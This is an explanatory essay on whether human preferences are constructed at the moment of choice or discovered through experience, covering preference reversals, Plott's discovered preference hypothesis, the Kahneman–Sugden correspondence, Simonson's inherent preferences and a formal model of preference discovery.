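# Constructed versus discovered preferences: do values become stable with experience?

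## What does it mean for a preference to be constructed or discovered?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, such as tea above coffee or a short commute above a private office. Researchers can't observe a ranking directly, so they have to elicit it, which means getting people to report it through a choice, a price or a rating. In standard economic theory, people have a complete ranking of their options, know it, and consult it when asked, so the elicitation procedure makes no difference. Many psychologists doubt this and think people often have no ranking ready, so they put one together while answering, from whatever the question and the setting bring to mind. This is called a constructed preference. Sceptics reply that people mostly do have preferences, discover them through experience, and then answer consistently.

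Both sides accept that the preference a person reports can differ from the one they hold. People misread questions and lose concentration. Sellers used to bargaining may ask for more than the least they would accept, even in a laboratory where this gains them nothing. A single odd answer therefore proves little. The interesting cases are anomalies, which are systematic departures from consistent choice. In *Anomalies*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) call a result an anomaly if economists can fit it into the standard theory only with difficulty or with implausible assumptions.

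One example is the buying and selling gap, people's tendency to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. When Kahneman and colleagues gave coffee mugs to half the students in a Cornell class, the median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75.

### Two bets

The anomaly that did most to start the argument is the preference reversal, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) offered 175 students two bets, a long shot with a 0.19 chance of winning £18 and a safer bet with a 0.81 chance of winning £4. The expected value, which is the chance multiplied by the prize and gives the average payout over many plays, was £3.42 for the long shot and £3.24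 for the safer bet. Each student put a selling price on each bet and also chose one to play. Based on the first prices they gave, 49 students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, while only 10 did the opposite.

Neither answer is strange by itself. A cautious person takes the safer bet, and a person with a taste for gambling values the long shot. The trouble comes from giving both answers. Suppose a student would sell the long shot for no less than £5 and the safer bet for no less than £3. If those prices are accurate, owning the long shot is exactly as good to her as having £5, and owning the safer bet is exactly as good as having £3. She would rather have £5 than £3, so she must rank the long shot above the safer bet. But she chose the safer bet. Written out, with ~ for "as good as" and > for "better than":

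long shot ~ £5 > £3 ~ safer bet > long shot

The long shot ends up above itself, and no single ranking can do that.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted this effect. They had noticed that people pricing a bet attend mostly to the amounts of money, while people choosing between bets attend mostly to the odds. They therefore expected that people would often choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the large one. The first experiment in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) had 173 students choose from pairs of this kind and name selling prices about an hour later. Across the six pairs in the main analysis, 127 students (73%) priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Most never reversed in the other direction. The choices were not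 close calls, since the students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness alone could produce these reversals. They assumed that each person truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p*, the same in both tasks, and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, at one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. Those three unknowns determine how often each combination of answers should occur, so they could calculate *p*(1 − *p*) from the observed frequencies. That product cannot be larger than 0.25, but in their three experiments it came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of *p* fits. The nearest possible value, one half, would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the answers.

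This rules out the possibility that people have one true ranking and make only random errors, but they could still have one true ranking and a steady bias in one of the tasks. Much of the later argument depends on that possibility.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that pricing bets and choosing between them involve different mental processes. A person pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards, usually not far enough. The safer bet needs only a small adjustment, but the long shot needs a large one, so people price the long shot too high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

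A later experiment by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman located the source of the inconsistency more exactly. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) explains that a reversal has two possible sources. People's preferences may be circular, or pricing and choosing may measure different things. To tell these apart, the experimenters added a cash option between a person's two prices, such as £4 for the student above. If she takes the long shot over £4, and £4 over the safer bet, her choices alone form a circle. If she takes £4 over a long shot that she has just priced at £5, she has overpriced it. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, while nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

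The same thing happens in choices that don't involve gambling. In another study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that spent less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make them equally good. If the missing figure was the $55 million cost of the programme that saved more lives, for example, an answer below $55 million implied that the person would choose the other programme. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

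### Built or found

Slovic thinks these results cast doubt on whether the ranking exists, because if different procedures yield different orders, it is hard to say which order is the person's own. He argues that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, people build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". He credits this idea to *Behavioral Decision Research* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1992) and to their later work. People may start from a convenient number and adjust it, rely on whichever feature matters most, or ignore the features that the options share. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) attributes this to limited mental capacity, which often leaves people without a well-defined preference when they need one.

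Slovic borrows a baseball joke from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The third umpire holds the constructed view. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring constructed preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and want a "building code" for the people who write the questions.

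Constructed preferences may not last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as salary and commute, before, during and after a choice between two job offers. At the moment of decision, the ratings had shifted to favour the offer the student was choosing. A week later, the desirability ratings had returned to about where they started, and in a second experiment preferences went back within 15 minutes. Simon and colleagues take this as evidence that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. It also suggests that the students had something to go back to, which fits less well with a strong version of the constructed view. But the return was incomplete. The weight students gave to features that counted against their chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 at the decision, and had recovered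 only to 4.75 a week later.

The discovered view starts from the same anomalies. Its best-known advocate is the economist Charles Plott. In 1979, he and David Grether set out to show that preference reversals were irrelevant to economics, but to their surprise the reversals survived nearly every control they could think of. Plott later proposed that people have coherent preferences and come to act on them given incentives, practice and feedback. On this view, a preference exists as body temperature does, and people report it as best they can, sometimes with a bias. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explain that if this is right, the anomalies do not refute the standard theory, because they are errors in what people say they prefer.

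The overpricing result fits this reading fairly well. The student may have a real ranking, with the safer bet on top, and just be bad at pricing long shots. But Slovic warns against reading too much into the word "overpricing", which means only that the price was high relative to the choice. It doesn't establish that the choice reflected the student's true preference.

According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers fall somewhere between the two camps. The paper gives the example of a first-time parent shopping for a baby stroller. He notices that some strollers are heavier than others, but he cannot tell whether weight is good (stability) or bad (hard to steer), or how much it should count against price, so he has to construct a preference in the shop. A parent who has already pushed a heavy stroller around for a year arrives wanting a light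 one and looks only at those. So people construct preferences when something is new to them and retrieve those preferences once they have experience of it.

This is sensible, and probably right about strollers, but it leaves open where the experienced parent's preference came from. She may have discovered a preference she already had, or she may have settled on an answer and kept it.

### Repeatable, consistent, already there

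"People come to have stable preferences" can mean three different things. Their answers may become repeatable, so that they give the same answer when asked the same question again. Their answers may become consistent with one another, so that choices and prices fit a single ranking. Or their answers may come to match a preference they had before anyone asked. Writers often switch between these meanings, but in practice people's answers can have one of these properties without the others.

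One student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment shows that repeatable answers can conflict. On all three occasions, he chose a nearly certain win of 400 points over a roughly one-in-three chance of 1,600. But he priced the nearly certain bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. In an interview afterward, Lichtenstein walked him through a money pump, a series of trades that loses points for anyone who sticks to such answers. He pays 550 points for the long shot, swaps it for the bet he prefers, and sells that bet for 401. He ends up with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and Lichtenstein can repeat the trades.

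The student immediately understood the problem. He could have made his answers consistent by lowering his price for the long shot to 399, but he refused because he would be doing it "just to make myself look rational." The bet was worth more to him than that, so by his own account the lower price would have been false.

Answers can even be repeatable and consistent without matching what the person would actually prefer. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, mention that one of them avoided celeriac for years, sure that she would dislike it, until she tried some and liked it. Until then, her choices had presumably looked like those of someone who knew her own tastes. To study this, they had 646 people spend a budget on imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. The experimenters fixed each fruit's value to each player in advance, but players saw only a rough estimate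 of that value until they tried the fruit. Players changed their minds mostly in the early rounds and then settled down. But they never tried some of the fruits, and their settled choices kept costing them money. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in an earlier paper also called *Preference Discovery*, likewise conclude from theory that choices become consistent with some stable ranking, which need not be the person's own.

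The experimenters could see the mistake because they had set the values themselves. With real tastes, nobody has known values to check the answers against. Asking again shows whether an answer is repeatable, and asking in a different way shows whether it is consistent with other answers, but neither by itself shows that the person had the preference before being asked. Unstable or inconsistent answers don't show that the preference was absent, either. A person could have a definite preference and report it badly, just as a patient has a temperature even if the thermometer gives a different reading every time.

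This matters for an AI system that predicts its human overseer's judgment instead of asking for it. If the overseer has no answer until asked, the system can at best predict the reply to one particular wording. For the two road-safety programmes, the two ways of asking would have called for opposite predictions.

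## What does the discovered preference hypothesis claim, and can it be tested?

Charles Plott made his fullest case for the discovered view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It starts from the difference between psychologists, who study individuals to learn how people think, and economists, who study them to learn how markets, committees and other groups behave. Most economists have taken little interest in the thinking itself. A theory can therefore be useful to them even if it describes people's first attempts at a task badly, as long as it describes what people do once they are used to the task.

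In a chapter quoted by Tufano (2008) in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Plott argues that people come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice". Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises the rest of the argument as follows. Various biases can influence what people do in an unfamiliar task, but with strong enough incentives and enough experience, they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect their stable underlying preferences. Plott calls rationality a "process of discovery", so he doesn't expect to find it in beginners.

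Lindsay (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Experience on Loss Aversion*, paraphrases Plott's stages of this process. At first, people don't fully appreciate what is in their own interest, and some of their behaviour looks random. When they face the same problem repeatedly, with suitable incentives and feedback, they develop a stable way of dealing with it. Later they recognise that the other people involved are also rational and begin to anticipate their actions. Plott expects behaviour to match economic theory only once people reach this last stage.

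A student selling a long-shot bet with an £18 prize might begin by asking £5, because £18 is a lot of money. After several rounds of missing sales she would have liked to make, she might settle on a price of £3. Eventually she might also expect the other sellers to know what their own bets are worth to them. This last step matters a great deal in a market but hardly at all to someone choosing between two jobs. The move from £5 to £3 is the important step for deciding whether people have preferences to discover.

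Other economists have set similar conditions. Lindsay cites Ken Binmore, who argued in 1999 that economic theory should predict laboratory behaviour only if the problem is reasonably simple and seems simple to the participants. They must also have adequate incentives and enough time for trial and adjustment.

Plott accepts that inexperienced people can be biased and that psychology should explain "deviations from the general tendencies." But he thinks the rational model explains the tendencies themselves, without help from psychology. *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003) explains that Plott also accepts random mistakes, and thinks inconsistent answers challenge the theory only when they go mostly in one direction, as they do when people overprice the long shot far more often than the safer bet. He denies that a beginner's inconsistent answers show that she has no preference.

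Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, trace this division of work to the start of the twentieth century, when Vilfredo Pareto reformulated a theory of choice that economists had previously based on psychology.

Even if Plott is right, anomalies could still do harm. Lindsay points out that people may face an economically important decision before they discover their true preferences. Someone buying a first house, for example, has had no practice.

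### Learning the auction and learning one's tastes

Plott thinks people discover their attitude to risk much as they discover other features of their environment. In their 2005 paper on the hypothesis, Braga and Starmer distinguish institutional learning, which is finding out how a task or market works, from value learning, which is finding out one's own tastes.

A common pricing procedure illustrates institutional learning. The experimenter asks a student the lowest price she would accept for a bet, then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells and receives the full offer. Suppose the bet is worth £3 to her, but she says £4 out of a habit of bargaining. If the offer is £3.50, she keeps a bet she would rather have sold. After this happens a few times, she says £3 because she understands the procedure better, not because she values the bet less.

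Tufano's experiment gave students a chance at value learning. He asked them how much money they would want for drinking 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a sweet soft drink. Each student had to drink a 30 ml sample before naming a price. A student who had expected the mixture to be tolerable could find out that it wasn't, which she couldn't have learned by practising with the pricing forms.

Many of the experiments that economists cite for the discovered view use repeated markets, which are much better suited to institutional learning. Loomes and colleagues distinguish repeated markets from repeated consumption. In a typical experimental market, people find out the price and whether they traded, but they may learn nothing about how much they enjoy what they are trading. In some experiments with bets, nobody plays a bet until the last round is over. If the gap between buying and selling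 prices closes under those conditions, people may simply have stopped bargaining. They could learn to report any valuation accurately, including one they had just made up.

Misunderstanding the market doesn't explain everything either. Lindsay describes an experiment in which people traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for a fixed sum of money, and there was no gap between buying and selling prices. When people traded mugs, pens and binoculars in the same kind of market, there was a gap. The lack of a gap for tokens suggests that people understood the market well enough, so the gap for mugs must have had some other source. It could have been uncertainty about their own tastes, which doesn't arise with a token worth a stated amount, or a real reluctance to part with a mug.

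Delaney and colleagues' imaginary-fruit game isolates value learning, because players had nothing to work out and only had to decide what to try. But the experimenters supplied the tastes, so the game can show how people would discover existing preferences if they had them, but it can't show that people have such preferences.

People may also be slow to learn how much they value some goods, even after decades of regular shopping. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, point out that trying something new means giving up something else. They conclude that people are less likely to learn their tastes if they are poor, impatient or averse to risk, or if the goods are rare, expensive or sold only in large quantities.

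### Seeing in fog

Daniel Kahneman replied to Plott in the same volume. He objected mainly to Plott's method of keeping the rational model wherever it works and bringing in special mechanisms wherever it fails. In a passage that Sugden quotes, Kahneman says Plott treats rationality as "latent when it is not manifest in the behaviour of the moment".

Kahneman compares this to a bad way of studying eyesight. People see remarkably accurately, but they also make systematic mistakes, such as overestimating distances in fog. A psychologist who followed Plott's method would treat accurate vision as normal and try to explain only the illusions. But the mistake in fog helps explain why people usually judge distance well. Nearby objects normally look sharper than distant ones, so people use blur as a sign of distance, which works on a clear day but misleads them in fog.

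Something similar could be true of bets. If Lichtenstein and Slovic were right that people price a bet by adjusting downwards from the prize, a student who does this will price a nearly certain win sensibly and a long shot too high. Since the same habit produces both prices, it would be odd to attribute the sensible one to her rationality and the inflated one to her psychology.

This is a good objection to Plott's method, but it doesn't refute his main claim. People who misjudge how far away a tree is in fog are mistaken because there is a real distance, which they could walk over and measure. The two sides disagree about whether people have real preferences to be mistaken about, so the analogy can't settle the dispute. If anything, it favors Plott, because it assumes there is something real to discover.

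A decade earlier, Plott had acknowledged in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the rational model, but argued that economists keep it because no other theory or principle accomplishes as much.

Kahneman once took a position close to Plott's. In 1979, he and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, a psychological alternative to expected utility theory, which is the standard account of rational choice under risk. In one short paragraph, they allowed that people normally correct anomalies in their preferences when they realise that those preferences are inconsistent, and that the anomalies persist when people have no chance to find this out. They offered no evidence for this. Sugden suspects that the concession was tactical, and that Kahneman and Tversky wanted to take on one dispute at a time.

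### How much experience is enough?

Plott's conditions include enough experience, which raises the question of how much is enough. Suppose people go through ten rounds of a task for real money and still reverse their preferences. A defender can reply that they needed twenty rounds, or larger prizes. If defenders can blame every surviving anomaly on too little experience, no experiment can count against the hypothesis. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) discuss this problem in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*.

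They would sometimes be right, though. Lindsay quotes Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, who think useful knowledge of this sort probably builds up over days or years, while an experiment lasts one to three hours.

Vernon Smith, another economist sympathetic to the discovered view, defends questioning the test. Smith (2002) explains in *Method in Experiment* that experimenters always test a theory together with assumptions about the experiment, for example that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions clear. When a result goes against the theory, experimenters in practice ask whether one of these assumptions was false, and run more experiments. Smith considers this good practice, and much better than the official rhetoric that they should conclude the theory is false.

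It is good practice only if they run the experiments, as Plott and David Grether did in 1979. They suspected that preference reversals came from a lack of incentives, so they paid one group a flat $7 and let another play or sell its bets for real money. Braga reports that 56% of choices of the safer bet conflicted with the students' own prices in the flat-fee group, compared with 70% in the real-money group. Grether and Plott also suspected that people were bargaining, so in a further experiment they asked for the sum that was exactly as good as the bet instead of a minimum selling price. This made little difference. They gave up both explanations because the predictions they had drawn from them failed.

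Researchers can treat experience in the same way by specifying the conditions before they see the results. In 1985, Knez and colleagues urged economists to suspend judgement on the gap between buying and selling prices until someone had examined it in repeated, market-like settings. Other researchers then ran those experiments, and the gap shrank in most but not all of them. A later paper, *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, also predicts what should happen under stated conditions. If Plott is right, people who repeatedly face similar decisions, see the consequences and have ample incentive to reflect should become more sensitive to probabilities over time.

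In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel formalize the hypothesis by treating each choice as depending on both the options available and when the person makes it. They can then work out what a sequence of choices should look like if the person is discovering a preference along the way.

Each time defenders of the hypothesis require more experience, they make it harder to refute but leave it fewer decisions to explain. According to Sugden, economists including Smith, Glenn Harrison and Binmore argued that the decisions most relevant to economics are those in which people get opportunities to discover and correct their anomalies. If discovery takes hundreds of trials, very few decisions about houses, pensions or surgery will qualify.

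Some results would be difficult for the discovered preference hypothesis to explain, however much experience it requires. In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that moderate market exposure eliminated the usual preference reversal and that further exposure encouraged the opposite one, which is hard to attribute to too little experience.

### Which answer is your own?

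In February 2015, Sugden sent Kahneman a draft paper he had written with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. It criticised economists who accept that people choose inconsistently, assume that they have coherent underlying preferences, and judge policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. One of its targets was libertarian paternalism, the proposal by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler that governments and firms should arrange options to help people choose what they would want to choose, without taking any options away. Sugden thought he was extending Kahneman's own objection to Plott, but Kahneman disagreed with the paper. Sugden published their emails in 2024.

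In the emails, Kahneman takes a weaker position than Plott. He accepts that people's choices depend on the context, but thinks people also have preferences about the context in which they choose. Most people, he says, feel that they express their "true self" better when they are calm, have time to reflect and see a question in broad terms. Someone who saves nothing may feel that her true self wants to save. When people give conflicting answers to different versions of the same question, they can sometimes say which answer represents them better.

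In one of his examples, a person arrives at a theatre and finds that she has lost either her ticket or the same amount in cash. Either way she has lost the price of a ticket and must decide whether to buy one. People are more willing to buy if they have lost cash. Kahneman reports that when people answered both questions, one immediately after the other, those who began with the lost ticket often switched from not buying to buying when they reached the lost cash. Those who began with the lost cash said they would buy, and gave the same answer for the lost ticket.

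People tended to carry over their answer about cash when that question came first, but to abandon their answer about the ticket when that one came first. If they only wanted to seem consistent, they would have carried over whichever answer they gave first. Kahneman infers that they regard the cash answer as closer to what they really want. This inference depends on comparing the two orders, because the people who began with the ticket may just have given the usual answer to each question.

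In Kahneman's other example, people can't choose between their own conflicting answers. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 and leave 400 to die, and the other is a gamble that might save everyone or no one. People tend to prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. Kahneman found that people who saw that their answers conflicted were "dumbfounded", a word he borrows from Jonathan Haidt. They had no strong feeling that either description brought out their real preference. "Preference is gone," he writes. He thinks the moral emotion attaches to the change, to saving people or letting them die, while the final outcomes are the same under both descriptions.

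Kahneman himself says that both observations were informal. He gives no numbers for either, and he advises caution about claims to speak for a person's true self. The examples are better evidence that the two reactions can occur than of how often they do. At least one other reaction is possible, since the student whom Lichtenstein interviewed saw the conflict between his choices and his prices and preferred to keep both.

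Sugden replied that Kahneman was still relying on hidden rationality, only in fewer places. If a person's true self endorses her calm answer about saving and disowns her impulsive one, then that self has a preference about saving that doesn't depend on context. Kahneman said the difference was that each person selects the best context for herself, one problem at a time. But Sugden pointed out that a policymaker can use those selections only if they are stable and predictable, in which case people do have hidden preferences about the matter. Kahneman accepted that they might, but thought such preferences were "certainly not rational in the classic sense" and merely less unreasonable than some alternatives.

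Kahneman and Sugden agreed on where they differed. Much of their disagreement is factual, since Kahneman thinks people can often identify the answer that represents them and Sugden is more sceptical. Sugden also reads Kahneman's remarks on dumbfounding as implying that a person's judgment about which context suits her best must not depend on the context in which she makes it. Kahneman's examples don't test this requirement. Someone who prefers her calm answers when calm and her impulsive answers when excited hasn't resolved the inconsistency, because her choice between the answers still depends on her state. To test the requirement, researchers would have to show people their conflicting answers more than once, in different settings, and see whether they kept the same one.

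### Where the predictions differ

If anomalies are errors, they should become less common when people receive feedback on them. This prediction separates Plott's hypothesis from the view that anomalies reflect what people really want. Some people may hate losing things, for example, and practice would give them no reason to sell a mug for less.

To make this an exact prediction, researchers have to specify how feedback corrects errors. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people correct the errors that have cost them something, and call this market discipline. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) work out what this implies for an auction in which the middle asking price becomes the market price and everyone who asked for less sells at that price.

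Take the student again who values her bet at £3 but asks £4. If the market price is £3.50, she misses a sale that she would have wanted. If the price is £5, she sells for £5, just as she would have done by asking £3. If the price is £2, she keeps the bet, which is also what she would want. Her mistake costs her something only when the price falls between her true value and her asking price. Writing *v* for her true value, *a* for her asking price and *p* for the market price, there are two costly errors:

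*a* ≥ *p* > *v* (she asks too much and misses a good sale)

*v* > *p* > *a* (she asks too little and makes a bad one)

Market discipline corrects only errors that cost traders money, so traders whose values are far from the market price can go on misreporting them indefinitely. Loomes and colleagues therefore predict that anomalies will become rarer in individual bids without necessarily disappearing. Anomalies should eventually disappear from market prices, however, because mistakes are costly for the traders who set those prices. Inconsistent answers should also become less frequent overall, not just more evenly balanced between the two directions, as they would if people only became more erratic.

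This is narrower than what Plott proposed, since he also expects people to learn by reflecting. A defender could fairly reply that a failure of market discipline doesn't show that reflection fails too, but would then need to say what reflection should change and by when.

Even a clear fall in errors could have a rival explanation, called shaping, in which people's valuations drift towards prices they have seen, even when those prices carry no relevant information. If the price is £3.50 and the student lowers her asking price from £4, she may be correcting a mistake or copying the price. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the price is £2. Her mistake has then cost her nothing, because the bet is worth £3 to her, so market discipline gives her no reason to change. If she is copying, she lowers her asking price anyway, and may end up asking less than £3.

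Tufano writes down a simple version of copying, in which people close a fixed fraction *θ* of the distance between their last bid and the last price:

new bid = old bid + *θ* × (last price − old bid)

If *θ* is one half, someone who bids £4 and then sees a price of £2 will bid £3 in the next round. Over several rounds, bids within a market become more alike, while bids in different markets can diverge because each group follows its own prices.

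Tufano assigns people to markets at random, so the average bid should start out about the same in every market. If people are discovering preferences they already had, the markets should still have about the same average bid as each other in the last round. This holds even if everyone begins by asking too much, since the bias and its correction should on average affect all the markets equally. If people are copying prices, some markets may settle high and others low.

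Isoni and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cues that researchers plant deliberately. They give groups of people information that changes the price they expect for a bet but has no bearing on what it is worth to anyone, then let them trade repeatedly. The groups have to trade separately, because people who all see the same price could converge just by copying it. If people are discovering preferences they already had, the groups' prices should converge as the effect of the cue wears off. If they are building their valuations around the cue, they may become just as consistent with practice, but those who started high will still ask for more.

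## Can people have preferences they have not yet found out about?

Plott's hypothesis requires people to have preferences before they know about them. In 2008 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, who had helped to show how easily context changes people's choices, proposed something similar. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) recounts that he did so after trying a new pillow and loving it, though he had been satisfied with the way he slept. He called such preferences inherent, meaning that they are lasting dispositions to like or dislike something. Context does not determine them, and people may not have noticed that they have them.

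In an easier example from Kivetz and colleagues, a child who has never eaten chocolate may already be disposed to like sweet things. When she first tastes chocolate and broccoli, she will probably want more of the chocolate, and it would be odd to say she made up this preference on the spot.

Simonson accepts that people often construct preferences, but he thinks researchers have exaggerated how much. Most people can't say what a good night's sleep is worth in pounds, or how to weigh comfort against price, but they can easily see that one pillow is softer than another at the same price. So they rely on whatever comparison is available, and in many experiments the researchers have supplied it.

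Suppose a shopper can't decide between a comfortable pillow at £40 and a basic one at £20. The shop then adds a £45 pillow that is slightly less comfortable than the £40 one. Nobody should buy the new pillow, but it makes the £40 pillow look like a good deal, and more people choose the £40 pillow. Huber, Payne and Puto demonstrated this effect in 1982. In Simonson's interpretation, the shopper doesn't know how to trade comfort against money but may still have a lasting taste for comfort.

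Kivetz and colleagues add that the decoy can only sway her if she already prefers more comfort to less and a lower price to a higher one. This is true, but believers in constructed preferences can agree with it. To rank the two original pillows, she also needs to know how much comfort is worth £20, and she seems to work that out in the shop. With unfamiliar products, people may not even know whether more of a feature is better. Hoeffler and Ariely describe a first-time parent who couldn't tell whether a heavy stroller was a good thing.

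Simonson also complains that researchers set people strange tasks. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory has to name the lowest price they would accept for a 0.19 chance of winning £18. Kivetz and colleagues agree, and point out that most researchers measure preferences only at the moment of decision and never check whether the effect lasts. But they also cite Hardie, Johnson and Fader, who found from shoppers' purchase records that losses weigh more heavily than gains in ordinary shopping too. Bell and Lattin later argued that differences between shoppers in their sensitivity to price account for at least part of this effect. Still, people do face strange tasks in real life, and choosing a surgical treatment is at least as unfamiliar as pricing a bet.

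### Lying on the pillow

Simonson expects inherent preferences to matter most when people experience a thing, because they have fewer comparisons to distract them. For example, someone lying on a pillow at night has no decoy pillow to compare it with.

Bettman, Luce and Payne, whose earlier work did much to establish the constructed view, replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that context can affect an experience as well as people's predictions about it. For example, a shopper may sleep better because she knows her pillow was expensive. They also find the word "inherent" unclear. They say that constructed preferences can be stable, and that researchers would do better to study the conditions under which preferences become stable.

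A constructed preference could be stable. Kivetz and colleagues point out that people may construct the same preference repeatedly because they keep meeting the same context. A commuter who buys a medium coffee every morning for ten years may have a lasting taste for that amount, or she may pick the middle size on the menu each time. Her past purchases can't show which is true, but her choice after the café adds a larger size might. If the old large becomes the new middle and she switches to it, she had been choosing the middle size rather than a particular amount.

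Kivetz and colleagues want to combine the two views. They start from an equation that Amos Tversky and Simonson wrote down in 1993:

*V*(*x*, *S*) = *v*(*x*) + *θ* × *g*(*x*, *S*)

Here *v*(*x*) is what option *x* is worth to the person regardless of context, *g*(*x*, *S*) is the boost it gets from the set of options *S* it appears in, and *θ* is the weight of that boost. Suppose a soft pillow is worth 10 to someone and a firm one is worth 8, but a decoy gives the firm one a boost of 6. If *θ* is 0.5, the firm pillow scores 8 + 3 = 11 and she buys it. If *θ* is 0.1, the firm pillow scores 8.6 and she buys the soft one. Kivetz and colleagues suggest that *θ* varies between people, products and settings, so the two camps could measure how much people construct their preferences instead of arguing about whether they do.

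This is a sensible research programme, but it assumes that *v*(*x*) exists, which is the point in dispute. Kivetz and colleagues warn that an equation of this kind may fit people's choices well without describing how people make them. The *v*(*x*) that a statistician estimates could simply be what a person's constructed answers have in common across the contexts in the data. Kivetz and colleagues also think that the effects of context can lastingly change a person's more stable preferences. If so, some preferences that look inherent may have begun as responses to context, such as a decoy option, decades earlier.

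### How could anyone tell?

Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is hard to test whether a particular choice came from an inherent or a constructed preference. The pillow may have awakened a dormant preference in Simonson, or something in the shop may have charmed him without his noticing. People can always attribute a new liking to either an unmeasured disposition or an unnoticed cue. Kivetz and colleagues ask critics to be lenient with a new idea, which seems fair, but it remains a proposal until someone finds a way to test it.

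Part of the difficulty is that people are already disposed to react in some way to everything they will ever meet, just as sugar is soluble before anyone drops it in water. Even a student who puts an inflated price on a long-shot bet was disposed to do so before she saw it. Believers in constructed preferences can accept this, but they deny that people are disposed to rank one thing above another *whatever the context*.

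The dispositions that Kivetz and colleagues describe are mostly too broad to produce such a ranking. Simonson used the motion-sensitive remote of the Nintendo Wii, a games console, as an example of something people could be inherently inclined to like before they encountered it. Kivetz and colleagues think it more likely that players had a taste for lifelike games, which became a preference for the remote once they encountered it. They also expect this step to be more abrupt and more sensitive to context. A player might therefore have a lasting taste for lifelike games but no settled ranking of two consoles until she encounters them.

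The best evidence would be a successful prediction. Researchers could find people who had tried neither chocolate nor salted nuts, presumably small children, measure how sweet they like their drinks, and write down which of them should prefer chocolate. They could then offer both foods, varying the order, descriptions and surroundings at random. If the predictions held in all these settings, the disposition would have existed before the first taste and been specific enough to produce a ranking. If most of the differences in choices came from the setting, the children would have been constructing their preferences. Kivetz and colleagues recommend work along these lines, including studies of children too young to talk and methods that detect a disposition before the person has encountered the product. Simonson's pillow story includes no such prediction, because he learned of his disposition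 only after he had the pillow.

Checking whether a preference lasts is a less informative way to tell whether it was discovered or constructed. It can identify the most fleeting constructions, such as the job ratings that Simon and colleagues saw shift during a decision and then largely shift back. But a person could also construct a preference on her first night with a pillow and keep it for life. Choosing may even help to create the preference. In *Does choice change preferences?* (2023), Alós-Ferrer and Granic warn that if it does, every procedure that elicits preferences through choices may interfere with what it is meant to measure. They consider the earlier psychological evidence for this effect insufficient because the experiments were flawed.

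### Alice and the celeriac

Even if Simonson and Plott are right that everyone has fixed tastes to discover, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig think people often would not discover them. One of the three avoided celeriac for years before finding out that she liked it. In the 2017 version of their theory, an imaginary woman called Alice has tastes that never change, but she doesn't know what they are. She acts on her beliefs about her tastes, and corrects a belief about something only by trying it.

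Their Alice can buy several goods at once and may need several tries to learn a taste. A simpler Alice, who eats one food per meal and learns from a single helping, is enough to show the main result. Write *β*ᵢ for the true value of food *i* to her, and *b*ᵢ(*t*) for the value she believes it has at meal *t*. Eating nothing is worth zero. At each meal some foods are available at random, and she eats whichever one she believes is best, or nothing if she expects to dislike them all. Her beliefs change as follows:

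*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *β*ᵢ if she eats food *i* at meal *t*

*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *b*ᵢ(*t*) if she does not

Now suppose she starts out believing that some food is bad, so that *b*ᵢ(0) < 0. She would rather eat nothing, so she leaves it at the first meal. Because she leaves it, she learns nothing about it, and *b*ᵢ(1) is the same negative number. She therefore leaves it at the next meal too, and so on:

*b*ᵢ(0) < 0, so *b*ᵢ(*t*) = *b*ᵢ(0) < 0 at every later meal *t*

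This argument does not depend on the true value *β*ᵢ, so she would never eat the food even if it were the best thing she will ever come across.

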